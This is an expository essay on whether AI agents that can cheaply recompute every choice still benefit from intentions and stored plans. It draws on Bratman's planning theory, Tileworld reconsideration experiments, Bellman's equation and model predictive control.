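# Whether AI systems that can cheaply reconsider every choice need intentions

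## What intentions are and why people form them

In the philosophy of action, an intention is a commitment to act in a certain way later, which a person does not normally reconsider. A traveller who books a Sunday evening flight has such a commitment. She packs with Sunday in mind, turns down a dinner invitation for that evening and asks someone to meet her at the airport, without asking herself every hour whether to fly. Suppose instead that a computer program has to get a passenger home, and that it can reconsider its choices using very little time or computing power. Every second, it uses whatever data it has on fares, traffic and weather to work out the best next step from scratch, then takes that step. The program may well put its passenger on the same plane, but its calculation on Saturday gives no weight to its result on Friday, so it has not settled on any plan before boarding.

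Whether the program lacks something useful depends on what intentions do for the people who form them. Discussions of that question usually start with the answer given by Michael Bratman, a Stanford philosopher who has worked on it since the early 1980s.

### Intentions, desires and partial plans

*Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) starts from intentions about the future and treats them as a distinct state of mind. An older approach reduces intention to desire and belief. On that approach, when someone raises her arm to hail a cab, her intention is just the fit between her act, her desire for a cab and her belief that raising her arm will bring one. An intention to fly home on Sunday would be some mixture of wanting to fly and expecting to. Bratman points out that he might want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper today, knowing that he cannot do both. He can rationally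 want both, since desires may conflict, but intending both would be irrational because no plan that contained both could succeed in the world as he believes it to be.

An intention is also more than a very strong desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), Bratman holds that even a person's strongest desire need not commit them to acting, whereas an intention does. The intention controls what they do when the time comes. Until then, it stays in place without a fresh decision, and they can base further reasoning on it.

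An agent can even aim at something without intending it in this sense. Bratman imagines an ambidextrous man playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to steer a missile into a target in each. He gets a reward for hitting either target, but he knows that both games shut down if both targets are about to be hit. It makes sense for him to try for both, because each is hard to hit, but intending to hit both would be irrational, for the same reason as with the basketball and the paper. Bratman concludes that when the man hits one target on purpose, he did not strictly intend to hit it; he intended something else, such as to try. Critics complain that this adds states of mind that look like intentions. If Bratman is right, the travel program's steady steering towards the airport is not yet evidence that it intends to get there.

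Most intentions belong to larger plans, and these plans leave many things undecided. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) describes a plan that covers some hours of the day and leaves others open. A plan may also fix an end and leave the means for later. For example, someone may decide to pick up a book on the way back from a lecture, but not which route to take or which credit card to use. People leave these gaps because they cannot foresee much, so a detailed plan for the distant future would mostly be wasted.

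Bratman places two demands on such plans. *Strong consistency* requires that the agent could carry out all her plans together in a world where her beliefs are true. *Means-end coherence* requires her to fill the gaps in her plans in time, with sub-plans at least as full as she thinks she now needs. *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) illustrates both with a trip of Bratman's own. He intends to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening. This plan creates a problem, because coherence requires him to decide how to get from the hotel to the airport before it is too late. An afternoon limousine would solve it, but he also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so consistency rules out the limousine before he has compared its price with anything. He weighs speed and convenience against cost only for the remaining options, a cab or a bus after the visit. If he settles on a cab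 at six, then at six he will normally set about taking one.

His earlier intentions determine which questions come up and which answers are eligible, but they do not enter this weighing as extra reasons for one side. If merely deciding to do something created a reason to do it, making a foolish decision could be enough to justify carrying it out, a problem philosophers call bootstrapping.

The 1988 paper applies the same idea to the design of a machine. A "compatibility filter" checks each new option against the machine's existing plans, and the machine normally weighs only the compatible ones. An override lets an incompatible option through if it meets conditions the designer has set, and the machine then reconsiders the plan itself. Bratman and colleagues insist that the filter must use little computation compared with deliberation, because its purpose is to reduce deliberation. If a machine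 could deliberate without using any resources, its designer would need some other reason to include the filter.

### Why not decide later?

Bratman asks why we don't just cross our bridges when we come to them. Part of his reply is that "we are not frictionless deliberators". Thinking takes time and uses up other resources, and there is little time for it at the moment of action. By deciding on Wednesday what to do on Sunday, a person lets her earlier thinking govern her later action. Bratman and colleagues add that the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely it is that something will change and undermine the assumptions it started from.

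The rest of the reply is that intentions help people coordinate with others and with themselves at other times. Bratman's spouse can arrange to meet his plane because he has settled on taking it. Someone who starts writing a book must make sacrifices early on, and she can justify them to herself more easily if she knows she won't use every setback as an excuse to reconsider the project. In the 1984 paper, Bratman calls the ability to settle on plans in advance "a kind of universal means", useful for pursuing very different goals.

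Accounts of Bratman's work differ on how far his case for intentions rests on people's limited cognitive resources and how far on their need to coordinate. Millgram, reviewing Bratman's 2018 essay collection *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, writes that Bratman at first understood plans as a device for managing limited cognitive resources. Yet in 1984 Bratman himself wrote that people bother with intentions about the future largely to aid coordination. The difference matters for an AI system that can reconsider every choice with little compute. Most of the original case for intentions would not apply to such a system if Millgram has the emphasis right, but much of it may still apply if Bratman's 1984 statement is the better guide.

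On either reading the case is a pragmatic one. People should have intentions, and should keep them consistent and coherent, because over the long run this helps them get what they rationally want. (Bratman later added a defence from the value of governing one's own life, which does not rest on usefulness alone.)

### How firmly an intention should hold

A person who constantly reconsidered her plans would get neither benefit from them, so Bratman treats leaving a settled matter alone as the normal case. It is harder to decide whether to reconsider when something changes. Suppose someone has chosen a play over a piano concert and finds at the box office that the tickets cost more than she expected, though she can still afford them. Or suppose she learns on the way that she could hear a string quartet instead. In both cases she can still see the play, but it is unclear whether she should reconsider.

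Bratman lists six positions on how firmly people should hold to a prior intention, and three of them bear directly on deliberation that takes little effort. The *interim-report view* comes from a remark by the philosopher Donald Davidson, who compared an intention about the future to an interim report on what looks best given present beliefs. If those beliefs turn out to be wrong, having formed the intention is generally no reason to act on it. On this view, the theatre-goer should keep his intention despite the higher price only if the play is still his best option.

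The *cost view* keeps all of that and adds the effort of reconsidering. Comparing the play with the quartet takes time, and he may also have to rethink other plans he has since built around the play. So he can reasonably go in to the play, even though he would have chosen the quartet if he had reconsidered, as long as the gain would have been too small to justify the effort.

Bratman's *coordination view* also takes into account how a habit of sticking to plans helps a person coordinate with others and with his later self. When two people arrange to meet for lunch, each is more willing to make the appointment, and to go out of her way to keep it, if she knows that the other seldom reconsiders such plans. Because this benefit comes from the habit, a person who often reconsiders could lose his lunch partners even if each act of reconsidering took no time or effort. Edward McClennen, a philosopher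 who pressed Bratman on this, wrote that coordination brings benefits "over and above" the time and effort saved in deciding. Bratman agreed, but he did not accept McClennen's view of resolute choice, which means carrying out an earlier plan because one adopted it, even when a fresh look would favour something else.

As the effort of reconsidering approaches zero, the cost view adds nothing to the interim-report view, because thinking again is worthwhile whenever it would lead to a better choice. The interim-report view is unaffected, since an agent that recomputes every second in effect issues a new report every second. The coordination view is harder to dismiss. However easily the other person can reconsider, his lunch partner needs to know whether he will turn up. If she can work out that his calculation at noon will still favour lunch, taking into account that she will be waiting at the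 table, she can rely on him without any standing commitment from him. If she can't work that out, or if the calculation would go against lunch, she needs something that recalculating doesn't provide. Easy reconsideration therefore undermines the coordination view only if recomputing can also secure coordination.

Bratman does not want people to be stubborn, so in his version of the view, habits of non-reconsideration govern only cases where it is not obvious that dropping the plan would be better. If it is obvious, and the person has no special reason to distrust her own judgement, she should reconsider. Such obvious cases are unusual for a human being with a lunch date or a half-written book. An agent that can reconsider without effort can make nearly every case obvious, so the habit would rarely apply. The value of being reliable would then count only if the agent included it when weighing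 the consequences of breaking the plan.

Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, gives the underlying point a mathematical form. An AI agent finds midway that its plan no longer works, for example because the airline has cancelled a flight. Leaving aside the option of giving up, the agent can repair the old plan or make a new one from scratch. Let $c_R$ and $c_P$ be the costs of repairing and of replanning, and let $\Delta$ be the amount by which the repaired plan is worse than the best fresh one. Replanning usually changes more of the old plan than repair does; let $m$ be the number of extra changes, and $\sigma$ the cost of each change, which arises because others have relied on the old plan. Repair is then the better choice when

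$$\sigma m + c_P > \Delta + c_R.$$

If replanning is free, $c_P$ is zero, and only $\sigma m$ can favour keeping the old plan. If nobody relies on the plan, $\sigma$ is also zero and the agent should replan. Tewari credits an informal version of this result to the planning researchers Cushing and Kambhampati, and traces the idea behind $\sigma$ to Bratman.

In one set of planning tests by Maria Fox and colleagues, which Tewari cites, replanning altered 66.0% of the original plan's first-step actions, while repair altered 8.9%. The model's weakness is that Tewari sets $\sigma$ by hand, as a stand-in for the burdens of coordination and oversight, without modelling how those burdens arise. The model therefore leaves open whether the people who rely on an agent need it to keep a plan or only need to be able to predict what it will do.

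### Recomputing agents and plan-keeping agents

Decision theory models an agent as choosing the action with the highest expected utility, which is the value of the possible outcomes weighted by how probable they are. In 1988, Bratman and colleagues allowed that this might be a plausible model of an idealised agent with unbounded resources, since "perhaps" such an agent could work out the best available action at each instant. But they objected that real agents need time to do the computing. Their concession concerns only computation, and they did not discuss there whether the idealised agent could also coordinate with others in this way.

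Roy (2008), in his doctoral thesis *Thinking before Acting*, concludes that an ideal agent has little use for partial plans, because it can settle at the outset what to do in every eventuality. He quotes the statistician Leonard Savage, who imagined the extreme case of a person who makes only one decision in his whole life, which is how to live. The ideal agent in Roy's model still has one use for intentions, which is to choose between equally good options. If deliberation takes no time or effort, an agent can either decide everything once or decide everything again at each step. Neither kind of agent needs a partial plan, provided, as Roy assumes, that its preferences are coherent enough for it not to want to change course along the way.

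The agent at issue here is the *recomputing agent*, which chooses afresh at every step and gives no weight to the mere fact that it chose something earlier. It still takes the effects of its earlier choices into account. If it bought a non-refundable ticket yesterday and its spouse is already driving to the airport, it considers both today because they are facts about its present situation. A *plan-keeping agent* follows a stored plan, held in memory or in writing, and reconsiders it only when something prompts it to, such as a cancelled flight.

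Both kinds of agent can look ahead. The travel program may simulate the whole journey every second to pick its next step, then discard the itinerary. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026), a conference abstract that draws on reinforcement learning (the study of how agents learn the value of actions from their outcomes), treats planning as this kind of simulation. Its evidence comes from tasks with several stages, in which people's first choices reflect both the odds of reaching each later stage and the rewards there. The abstract concludes that agents select ends and means together, so intentions don't end deliberation and don't have to come before planning. This is a fair challenge to the order of events in Bratman's account. It is less of a challenge to his reasons for having intentions, because participants in such experiments have no commitments to keep, such as appointments with other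 people.

Some AI systems are clearly designed to keep plans. *Proactive AI* (2026), which cites Bratman and his co-authors for the idea that plans spare an agent from deciding everything afresh, represents a conversational assistant's future messages together with occasions for reconsidering them. Many agents built on language models are harder to classify. Such an agent may write out a plan at the start, then react one step at a time without consulting it again, even though the plan remains in the record. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) calls this mismatch the "Plan Declaration–Execution Gap" and notes that success at the task does not reveal it, because an agent can also reach its goal by an inefficient route, by memorisation or by chance. A more direct check would be to change the written plan midway, keep everything else the same, and see whether the agent's next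 step changes.

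## Saving deliberation, and what remains of this reason when deliberation is cheap

Deliberation takes time and effort, so an agent saves both by leaving a settled question settled. Of Bratman's reasons for having intentions, this is the one that fast, easy computation could weaken most. How strong it remains depends on how much time and effort reconsidering takes and what it is likely to achieve.

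### Bratman's test for reconsidering

Bratman imagines an agent who has formed an intention and then learns something relevant, such as the price of the theatre tickets. Reconsidering directly serves what she wants only if it would change her plan and the change would benefit her enough to justify the time and effort, including that of rethinking any plans she has built around the first one. Bratman calls such cases "would-change/worth-it". In other cases she does better not to reconsider, because her plan would either stay the same or improve too little to justify the effort.

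The test is hard to use because the agent has to do much of the thinking she hoped to avoid just to know whether a second look would change the plan. Bratman answers that people mostly rely on habit, and that anyone who regularly deliberated about whether to reconsider would get "hopelessly tangled up". He counts a habit as reasonable if it serves the person well enough over the long run. For AI systems, he conjectures more boldly that a designer can pick the strategy with the best long-run results and build it in, even if it sometimes holds the system to a plan when dropping the plan would obviously be better.

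### The filter and the override

The 1988 design by Bratman and colleagues gives a machine a habit of this kind. The machine's options come from two components. A "means-end reasoner" proposes ways to complete plans the machine has already adopted. If the machine plans to read a certain book, for example, the reasoner may propose going to the library or the bookshop. An "opportunity analyser" proposes options when the machine's surroundings change.

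The compatibility filter then lets through the options that fit the existing plans, while the override checks the others against its list of conditions. If a blocked option meets one of these conditions, the machine weighs it against the part of the plan it conflicts with, and may still keep the plan.

Bratman and colleagues suggest two ways to limit the computation the filter needs. It could check only whether two activities overlap in time and place. Or it could use quick but imperfect reasoning, which will sometimes let through options that conflict with the plan (a "leaky" filter) or block options that don't (a "clogged" one).

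The override will make mistakes too, and Bratman and colleagues illustrate them with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out to fix a dead screen and brings a new picture tube, on the assumption that the old one has burnt out. Six things might then happen:

| What Rosie finds | Does it reconsider? | Result | Did this pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contrast is off | Yes | It turns the contrast up | Yes, the saving is large |
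| The old tube is repairable | Yes | It repairs the tube, which is slightly better | No, the weighing cost more than the gain |
| The old tube is repairable but near the end of its life | Yes | It fits the new tube as planned | No, thinking changed nothing |
| There is a spare tube, worse than Rosie's own | No | It fits its own tube | Yes |
| There is a slightly better spare, and comparing them is easy | No | It fits its own tube | No |
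| There is a slightly better spare, but comparing them would crowd out important work | No | It fits its own tube | Yes |

No setting of the override avoids every bad outcome, because a stricter override means less wasted thinking but more missed chances. If tubes are very expensive, it may be a good rule for Rosie to reconsider whenever there is an alternative to fitting a new one, although the rule will sometimes waste its time. If one tube is about as good as another, ignoring the spare is the better rule. Bratman and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the machine might adjust the setting itself as it detects whether it is reconsidering too often or too rarely.

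Suppose that comparing the tubes takes no time and doesn't displace anything else. In the second row, Rosie was right to reconsider, since the repair was slightly better. In the third row, it loses nothing by thinking. In the last row, it should have compared the tubes. Reconsidering now does at least as well as refusing to reconsider in all six cases.

### How cheap is cheap enough?

Suppose an agent is carrying out a plan, and at each step there is a 5% chance that reconsidering would reveal an option worth 10 more than carrying on. The agent loses the option if it doesn't take it then. Each time the agent reconsiders, this reduces its payoff by $c$, in the same units. Always reconsidering therefore gains the agent an average of $0.05 \times 10 - c = 0.5 - c$ per step compared with never reconsidering, so it is the better policy of the two when $c$ is below 0.5.

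A third agent first runs a quick check, which stands for the filter and the override together. The check costs 0.05 per step. It catches 80% of the good options and raises a false alarm in 10% of the other cases. So the agent reconsiders in $0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.1 = 13.5\%$ of steps, and it nets

$$0.8 \times 0.5 - 0.05 - 0.135c = 0.35 - 0.135c.$$

| Cost of reconsidering, $c$ | Always reconsider | Use the filter | Never reconsider |
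|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.50 | −0.06 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.50 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0 |

The agent should never reconsider when the deliberation cost is above about 2.6, should use the filter when it is between 2.6 and about 0.17, and should always reconsider when it is below 0.17. At the bottom of the table, the filter does worse than always reconsidering because it misses one good option in five, which loses 0.1 per step, and running it loses another 0.05. The computation it saves there is worth less than these two losses combined.

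The lower threshold depends on how good the filter is. A perfect filter with the same overhead of 0.05 would still be worth having until $c$ fell to about 0.053. Filters therefore don't all become useless at the same value of $c$. At $c = 0$, however, even an agent with a perfect filter and no overhead would only do as well as one that always reconsiders.

### The Tileworld experiments

In 1990 Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette built a testbed for such questions. Tileworld is a simulated grid on which a single agent earns points by pushing tiles into holes. New holes open while the agent is at work, so it may be heading for one hole when a better one appears. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, describes how Pollack and Ringuette's agent chose. In the more elaborate of two versions, it deliberated by working out a "likely value" for each hole $h$:

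$$LV(h) = \frac{\text{score}(h)}{\text{dist}(a,h) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} 2\,\text{dist}(h,t_i)}$$

Here $a$ is the agent and $t_1, \dots, t_n$ are the tiles needed to fill the hole. The override was simpler because it compared only the scores. It passed a new hole on to deliberation if that hole was worth at least a set number of points more than the current one.

Because this formula is so short, filtering options saves the agent little deliberation. Pollack and Ringuette wrote that if deliberation is extremely simple, "it may be redundant to posit separate deliberation and filtering ...". The same point applies outside Tileworld to any system that can evaluate its options about as fast as it can filter them.

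David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified Tileworld in 1991 to compare agents that reconsidered their plans on a timer. A "cautious" agent reconsidered at every clock tick, a "bold" one only after it had finished its current plan, and others fell in between. According to Cariani, the bold agent did best when the world changed slowly, because it wasted no time reconsidering its plans, and the cautious agent did best when the world changed very fast.

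*Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* (Pollack, 1994) reported a larger experiment in a richer Tileworld. Tiles and holes now had shapes, and matching them earned extra points. The agent could carry several tiles at once, but doing so burned more fuel. These additions gave the agent more to think about. Pollack ran 51 trials for each combination of 14 levels of commitment and 11 rates of change in the world. Each trial lasted 80,000 ticks, where a tick is the time the agent takes to move one unit of distance. The least committed agent interrupted its work to weigh every change it noticed, while the most committed seldom reconsidered before its plan was complete.

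The most committed agent scored higher at every rate of change. Its advantage was modest, and it was statistically significant in all but the slowest and fastest worlds. The advantage grew with the rate of change up to a point, then shrank.

Pollack explains the curve with two opposing effects. In a slow world, few new options appear, and the agent has time to consider them all. As the world speeds up, more options appear and there is less time for each, so the agent gains more by not considering them. But an agent in a fast world completes only a small share of its possible tasks, so each missed opportunity matters more, which reduces the advantage of commitment.

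Kinny and Georgeff's cautious agent did better in fast-changing worlds, but Pollack's results there were different. One likely reason is that Pollack's agents filtered options by what they offered, while Kinny and Georgeff's decided when to reconsider by how much time had passed. Cariani argues more generally that elapsed time is a poor guide to whether anything worth reconsidering has happened.

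Neither experiment answers the question of free deliberation as directly as one from 2001. Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, varied the price of planning itself. Making a plan took their agent 0, 1, 2 or 4 time steps, during which the world carried on changing. The grid measured 20 by 20, the agent only had to reach a hole to score, and each setting had 25 trials of 15,000 steps. They compared a bold agent, a cautious one that replanned before every move, and an adaptive one that used a rule of thumb. The adaptive agent reconsidered when its distance to the current hole was greater than

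$$\frac{\text{average distance to a place on the grid}}{\text{estimated number of new holes since it last deliberated}}.$$

When planning took no time, the bold agent outscored the cautious one in worlds that changed slowly. The cautious agent did better once the rate of change passed about 28 on a scale from 1 to 80. The adaptive agent outscored both at every rate. As planning became slower, the cautious agent's score fell most, because it planned most often. When planning took four steps, the bold and adaptive agents scored about the same, though the adaptive one made far fewer moves.

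So fast planning and a fast-changing world both favour frequent reconsideration, and slow planning favours commitment, roughly as one would expect from Bratman's test. The unexpected results came when planning took no time and the world changed slowly. An agent that replans instantly can always choose to carry on as before, so if it chooses well it shouldn't do worse than an agent that never replans. Yet it did do worse, and the adaptive agent also beat it by reconsidering less often.

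Saved computation can't be the explanation, because there was none to save. Schut and Wooldridge appeal to the intuition that one should stick to a plan when little is likely to change, but that doesn't explain how checking hurt the cautious agent. One possible cause is how the agents chose their targets. They always went for the nearest hole, whatever lay beyond it, and an agent that keeps applying such a short-sighted rule may keep changing course. If so, the harm came from the rule itself, not from the computation needed to apply it.

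Another of their findings goes against the test. The adaptive agent kept to its plans *less* when planning was slower, whereas by Bratman's reasoning slower planning should make reconsidering worthwhile less often. Schut and Wooldridge point out that more can change during a longer planning period, which makes it attractive to replan sooner. Their rule of thumb also has no term for planning time, so the agent could not directly respond to slower planning by replanning less. Cariani finds the rule arbitrary for other reasons. For example, it leaves out how close the new holes are, and it makes the agent less likely to reconsider near the edge of the grid, where the average distance to other places is larger.

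### What Tileworld leaves out

Schut and Wooldridge's agent could see the whole grid and knew how fast holes appeared. Its moves always worked, and its planner always found the quickest route to the hole it had chosen. So the agent could check a plan by computation alone, without first gathering information, and it never reconsidered because of a faulty observation. It was also alone on the grid, so changing its mind affected no other agent. The experiments can therefore show how commitment saves thinking time, but not what it contributes to coordination.

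In *Intention reconsideration in theory and practice* (2000), Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues complained that earlier work had used environments that were too simple. Their example is Milou, a robot that collects potato crisps from two rooms in a food factory and takes them to a laboratory. In a simulated run with noisy sonar sensors, Milou sets off for room A and finds the door closed. The robot's movement-control program continuously rates the adequacy of the current plan from 0 to 1, and the rating drops to 0 at the closed door. The program then finds another way in, through a cluttered corridor, but rates it at only 0.2. A separate program, which chooses the robot's goals, responds to the low rating by sending Milou to room B first.

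Parsons and colleagues point out that a robot that didn't detect the failure might circle outside the door forever. A single run can't show how well the method works, but this one illustrates a need that has little to do with saving computation. However fast Milou computes, it needs its sonar to find out that the door is closed, and the sonar can be wrong. An agent that mistakenly believes the door is open will keep heading for it, even if it recomputes its choice ten times a second.

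### Are conversation and creative work different?

Cariani accepts that an agent whose computing power is effectively unlimited for its task needs no separate filter, because it could always deliberate from scratch over all its options. But he thinks that supposing all interesting tasks are like this reflects a narrow view of planning. His first counterexample is conversation, where planning includes choosing a topic and when to leave it. He denies that brute computing power can settle such choices. His other example is finishing a half-made work of art or a script.

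These tasks are hard because nobody can list the options in advance, and the value of each depends on what might follow it. A dull remark may lead to the best part of the evening. But Cariani doesn't estimate how much computation it would take to choose a topic well, so his examples show only that we can't assume it would take little.

A language model can produce its next remark quickly on any topic, but it doesn't first compare every direction the conversation might take. It relies on some shortcut in place of full deliberation, which is all Cariani's argument requires, so its speed doesn't make it a counterexample. The shortcut need not be an intention, however. A system could sketch a handful of continuations before each remark, choose the most promising and keep no plan. When deliberation takes a lot of time or computation, an agent has a reason to limit it, and storing a plan is one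 of several ways to do so.

Cariani's own proposal is a cheaper and more general override. An agent's overall judgement of an option usually depends on several factors, and it can often read some of these at almost no cost. In Tileworld they might be the score of a hole and its distance. If $d_i$ stands for one of these factors, the agent reconsiders when a new option is better than the current one by more than a set threshold on at least one of them:

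$$d_i(\text{new}) - d_i(\text{current}) > \tau_i.$$

Someone with tickets for a Broadway musical would reconsider on hearing that a favourite musician was playing nearer home, without first working out what cancelling the trip would involve. The rule can miss an option that is slightly better in every respect, because none of the differences may be large enough to trigger it. Cariani doesn't expect an override to be perfect, since one that let through only options the agent would go on to choose would leave nothing to deliberate about. He hasn't tested the rule against its rivals, and calls for simulations to do so.

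### What "cheap" means

Whether deliberation is cheap depends on what is at stake. In the calculation above, reconsidering at a cost of 2 was a bad habit because a better option was worth only 10. If it were worth more than about 168 and nothing else changed, always reconsidering would beat the filter. A minute is a short time for a program to spend comparing two flights if one of them misses a connection, but too long if they differ only in seat colour.

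Whether reconsidering at every step is worthwhile also depends on how frequent the steps are. Suppose the agent divides the same period into a hundred times as many steps, while good options turn up no more often than before. The chance of finding one at any given step falls from 5% to 0.05%, and always reconsidering now gains only 0.005 per step before subtracting the effect of deliberation. If each deliberation reduces the payoff by 0.1, which was acceptable with the longer steps, the reduction is now twenty times the gain. For an agent that recomputes every second, each computation must reduce the payoff very little, or the agent must have a reason to expect that a second can make a difference.

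Whether a computing bill is too high therefore depends on the task. Spending $2,000 on computing may make sense if it brings a research result weeks earlier, but it would be absurd for rearranging a dinner.

Delay can matter even when computation is free. Schut and Wooldridge's 2001 survey, *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, calls an environment static if it can't change while the agent deliberates. Slow deliberation does no harm in a static environment, but in other environments the last seat may sell while the agent is still comparing fares. In their Tileworld experiments, too, the only drawback of planning was the time steps it took.

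Sometimes the agent is waiting for information. The survey mentions MYCIN, an early program that advised doctors on infectious diseases. If a laboratory needed 48 hours to identify an infection, MYCIN could not reach a decision before then, although a doctor often has to act on the first signs of bacterial growth. A faster computer would not have shortened the wait, because the bacteria needed time to grow. The doctor needs a decision about what to do in the meantime.

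In a 2015 project, van Zee and Icard reduce the matter to a single choice. Their agent has a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation, but the world keeps changing and the policy goes out of date. At each moment the agent can either act on its current policy or stop to compute a new one. If computing took no time, the agent could do both and wouldn't have to choose.

Every actual system needs some time or other resources to reason. *Strategies, scheduling effects, and the stability of intentions* (1992), a reply to Bratman, argues that any such system has to schedule its thinking, and that its intentions resist reconsideration partly as a by-product of the schedule. The travel program that recomputes every second has a little of this stability, since it acts on its last result until the next one is ready. But it reopens the question every second whether or not anything has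 happened, so its last result is not yet an intention.

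## When recomputing every choice does as well as keeping a plan

The travel program gives no weight to its earlier results, and there is a mathematical argument that it does no worse for ignoring them. The argument goes back to Richard Bellman, an American mathematician who worked out in the 1950s how to make a series of choices when each one affects the next. Under certain conditions, an agent that chooses afresh at every step does at least as well, on average, as any agent that keeps to a plan.

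### Bellman's equation

A *Markov decision process* is a model of an agent that makes one choice after another in an uncertain world. *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent* (Simari and Parsons, 2004) builds it from a set of states and a set of actions. A state includes everything about the present situation that affects what will happen next and what it is worth. Each action in each state brings an immediate reward and has some probability of leading to each state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and the action, not on how the agent reached that state.

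Let $V(s)$ be the highest total reward that an agent in state $s$ can expect from now on. Bellman's equation is

$$V(s) = \max_a \left[\, r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\,V(s') \,\right].$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for action $a$, $s'$ is the state that comes next, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over the possible next states according to their probabilities. So the value of an action is what it brings now plus the value of where it leads, assuming that the agent continues to choose well. (In tasks with no fixed end, a discount usually makes later rewards count for less.)

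Suppose a driver is approaching a junction where she can take the main road or a side road. The main road has a 70% chance of being clear. It is worth 10 to her if it is clear and 0 if it is blocked, while the side road is worth 8 either way. She can't see whether the main road is blocked until she reaches the junction. If she chooses then, she will take the main road if it is clear and the side road if it isn't, so before she arrives, her expected value is $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 8 = 9.4$.

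If she had to fix her whole route at home, the main road would be worth $0.7 \times 10 = 7$ and the side road 8. The best fixed sequence of actions is therefore worth 8, and she would lose 1.4 by choosing before she left.

However, a plan can have branches. "Take the main road if it is clear and the side road if not" is also worth 9.4, so recomputing has an advantage only over plans that leave out some of what might happen, as most human plans do.

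Suppose two drivers reach the junction in identical circumstances, except that at breakfast one decided to take the main road and the other the side road. If those decisions had no effect on the world, both drivers have the same options, with the same rewards and probabilities, so the same action is best for both. This reasoning also applies to each earlier choice, back to the start. An agent that remembers its decisions and acts on them therefore can't expect to do better than one that chooses the best action using only the current state.

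Recomputing also produces steadier behaviour than one might expect. If a policy is best at the outset, the rest of it is still best in any state it leads to, because otherwise the agent could have improved the whole policy by improving that part. So when the driver recalculates at the junction, she chooses the same action that the best branching plan would have given her.

### Looking ahead without committing

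The travel program can look far ahead and then discard its plan. Engineers do the same with *model predictive control*, a method for running chemical plants, heating systems and vehicles. At each step, the controller

1. measures the present state,
2. uses a model to find the sequence of actions with the best predicted result over some period ahead,
3. carries out only the first action in that sequence, and
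4. measures the state again and makes a new plan, for a period that now ends one step later.

An office heating system might plan 24 hours ahead but be bound to each plan for only 15 minutes, because it then makes a new one. At four in the morning it turns on the heating, because electricity is cheap and people will arrive at eight. At a quarter past four, a new forecast predicts a mild morning, and the system turns the heating down.

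Many controllers begin each search from the previous sequence of actions, shifted forward by one step. This saves computation, but the controller still replaces the old sequence whenever the search finds a better one.

Replanning at every step does not guarantee Bellman's value, though. A simple controller compares fixed sequences and ignores that it can choose again later. Suppose the driver could turn off before the junction onto a third road worth 8.5. A controller that compares fixed routes would take it, because the side road is worth 8 and the main road 7. But driving on to the junction is worth 9.4. To get that value, the agent has to include its later choices in the calculation, but it doesn't have to commit itself to any of them.

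### How past decisions still count

The effects of earlier choices can keep a recomputing agent on course. Suppose a traveller can take a flight that is worth \$300 to her and costs \$200, or a train that is worth \$240 and costs \$150. The flight would leave her \$100 better off and the train \$90, so she buys a non-refundable plane ticket. Then the train fare falls to \$100. If she had bought nothing, she would now choose the train, which would leave her \$140 better off. But she already has the plane ticket, so flying would give her \$300 of value at no further cost, and she still chooses the flight when she compares the options again.

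An agent that recomputes every choice would also fly, because the ticket is part of its present state. Its earlier decision to fly gives it no further reason to do so. If a friend offered it a free journey worth \$310, it would accept and leave the ticket unused.

*Decision Theoretic Planning and the Bounded Rationality of BDI Agents* (Boella, 2002) uses this effect to partly explain why intentions are stable. An agent partway through a plan has already done some of the work, whereas a new plan has to start from scratch, perhaps from a worse position. Boella borrows an example about a film that should earn \$200 million. The studio has already spent \$200 million, needs another \$85 million to finish, and has no use for an unfinished film. It will lose money overall, but it should still finish, because from now on it pays \$85 million to get \$200 million.

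Boella also discusses an awkward case from Castelfranchi and Conte, in which a lucky agent keeps getting better offers, switches to each in turn and never achieves anything. He replies that every switch uses up resources, so the next offer has to be better still. Another possible reply, based on Bellman's equation, is that an agent that expects more offers should include its own later switches when it calculates what a plan is worth, and a series of switches that never ends in a reward is worth nothing. The agents most at risk of endless switching are those that value each new plan as though they were certain to finish it.

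### What the argument assumes

The case for recomputing depends on five conditions, and intentions could have a job wherever one of them fails.

- *The state carries all the relevant information.* An agent that can't observe everything can use its probabilities for the possible situations as its state. It updates them after each action and observation, so it doesn't need to remember the earlier evidence, but it must not lose the probabilities themselves. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study environments that look alike at some point but call for incompatible actions. An agent that has forgotten which environment it is in can't recover the answer by thinking harder. A stored plan could preserve the result of its earlier reasoning, although a record of the probabilities would do as well.
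- *The computation is accurate.* If each fresh estimate contains errors, the agent may change course because of the errors, and keeping to a plan could prevent this.
- *Ties do no harm.* Suppose an agent will get 1 for reaching a goal, at no cost and with no deadline or discount. Waiting one more step is then exactly as good as setting off, and an agent that breaks the tie in favour of waiting will never arrive. An intention to go now would break the tie once and for all.
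- *Preferences are complete and stable.* Completeness means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or finds them equally good. If it can't compare them, or if its preferences change along the way, a series of choices that each look reasonable may turn out badly, and an intention could hold the series together.
- *Nothing and nobody responds to what the agent is expected to do later.* Bratman's spouse drives to the airport because she expects him to be on the plane. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, extend the state to include models of other agents, so a recomputing agent can take their beliefs into account. But it can't go back and change what they expected, and an intention might have given them something to rely on.

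### Plan-based agents and optimal policies

Computer scientists have used Bratman's account to design a family of software agents called belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. Such an agent chooses goals from among its desires and then finds plans to achieve them. The survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) notes that most of these agents choose from sequences of actions fixed in advance rather than computing their plans.

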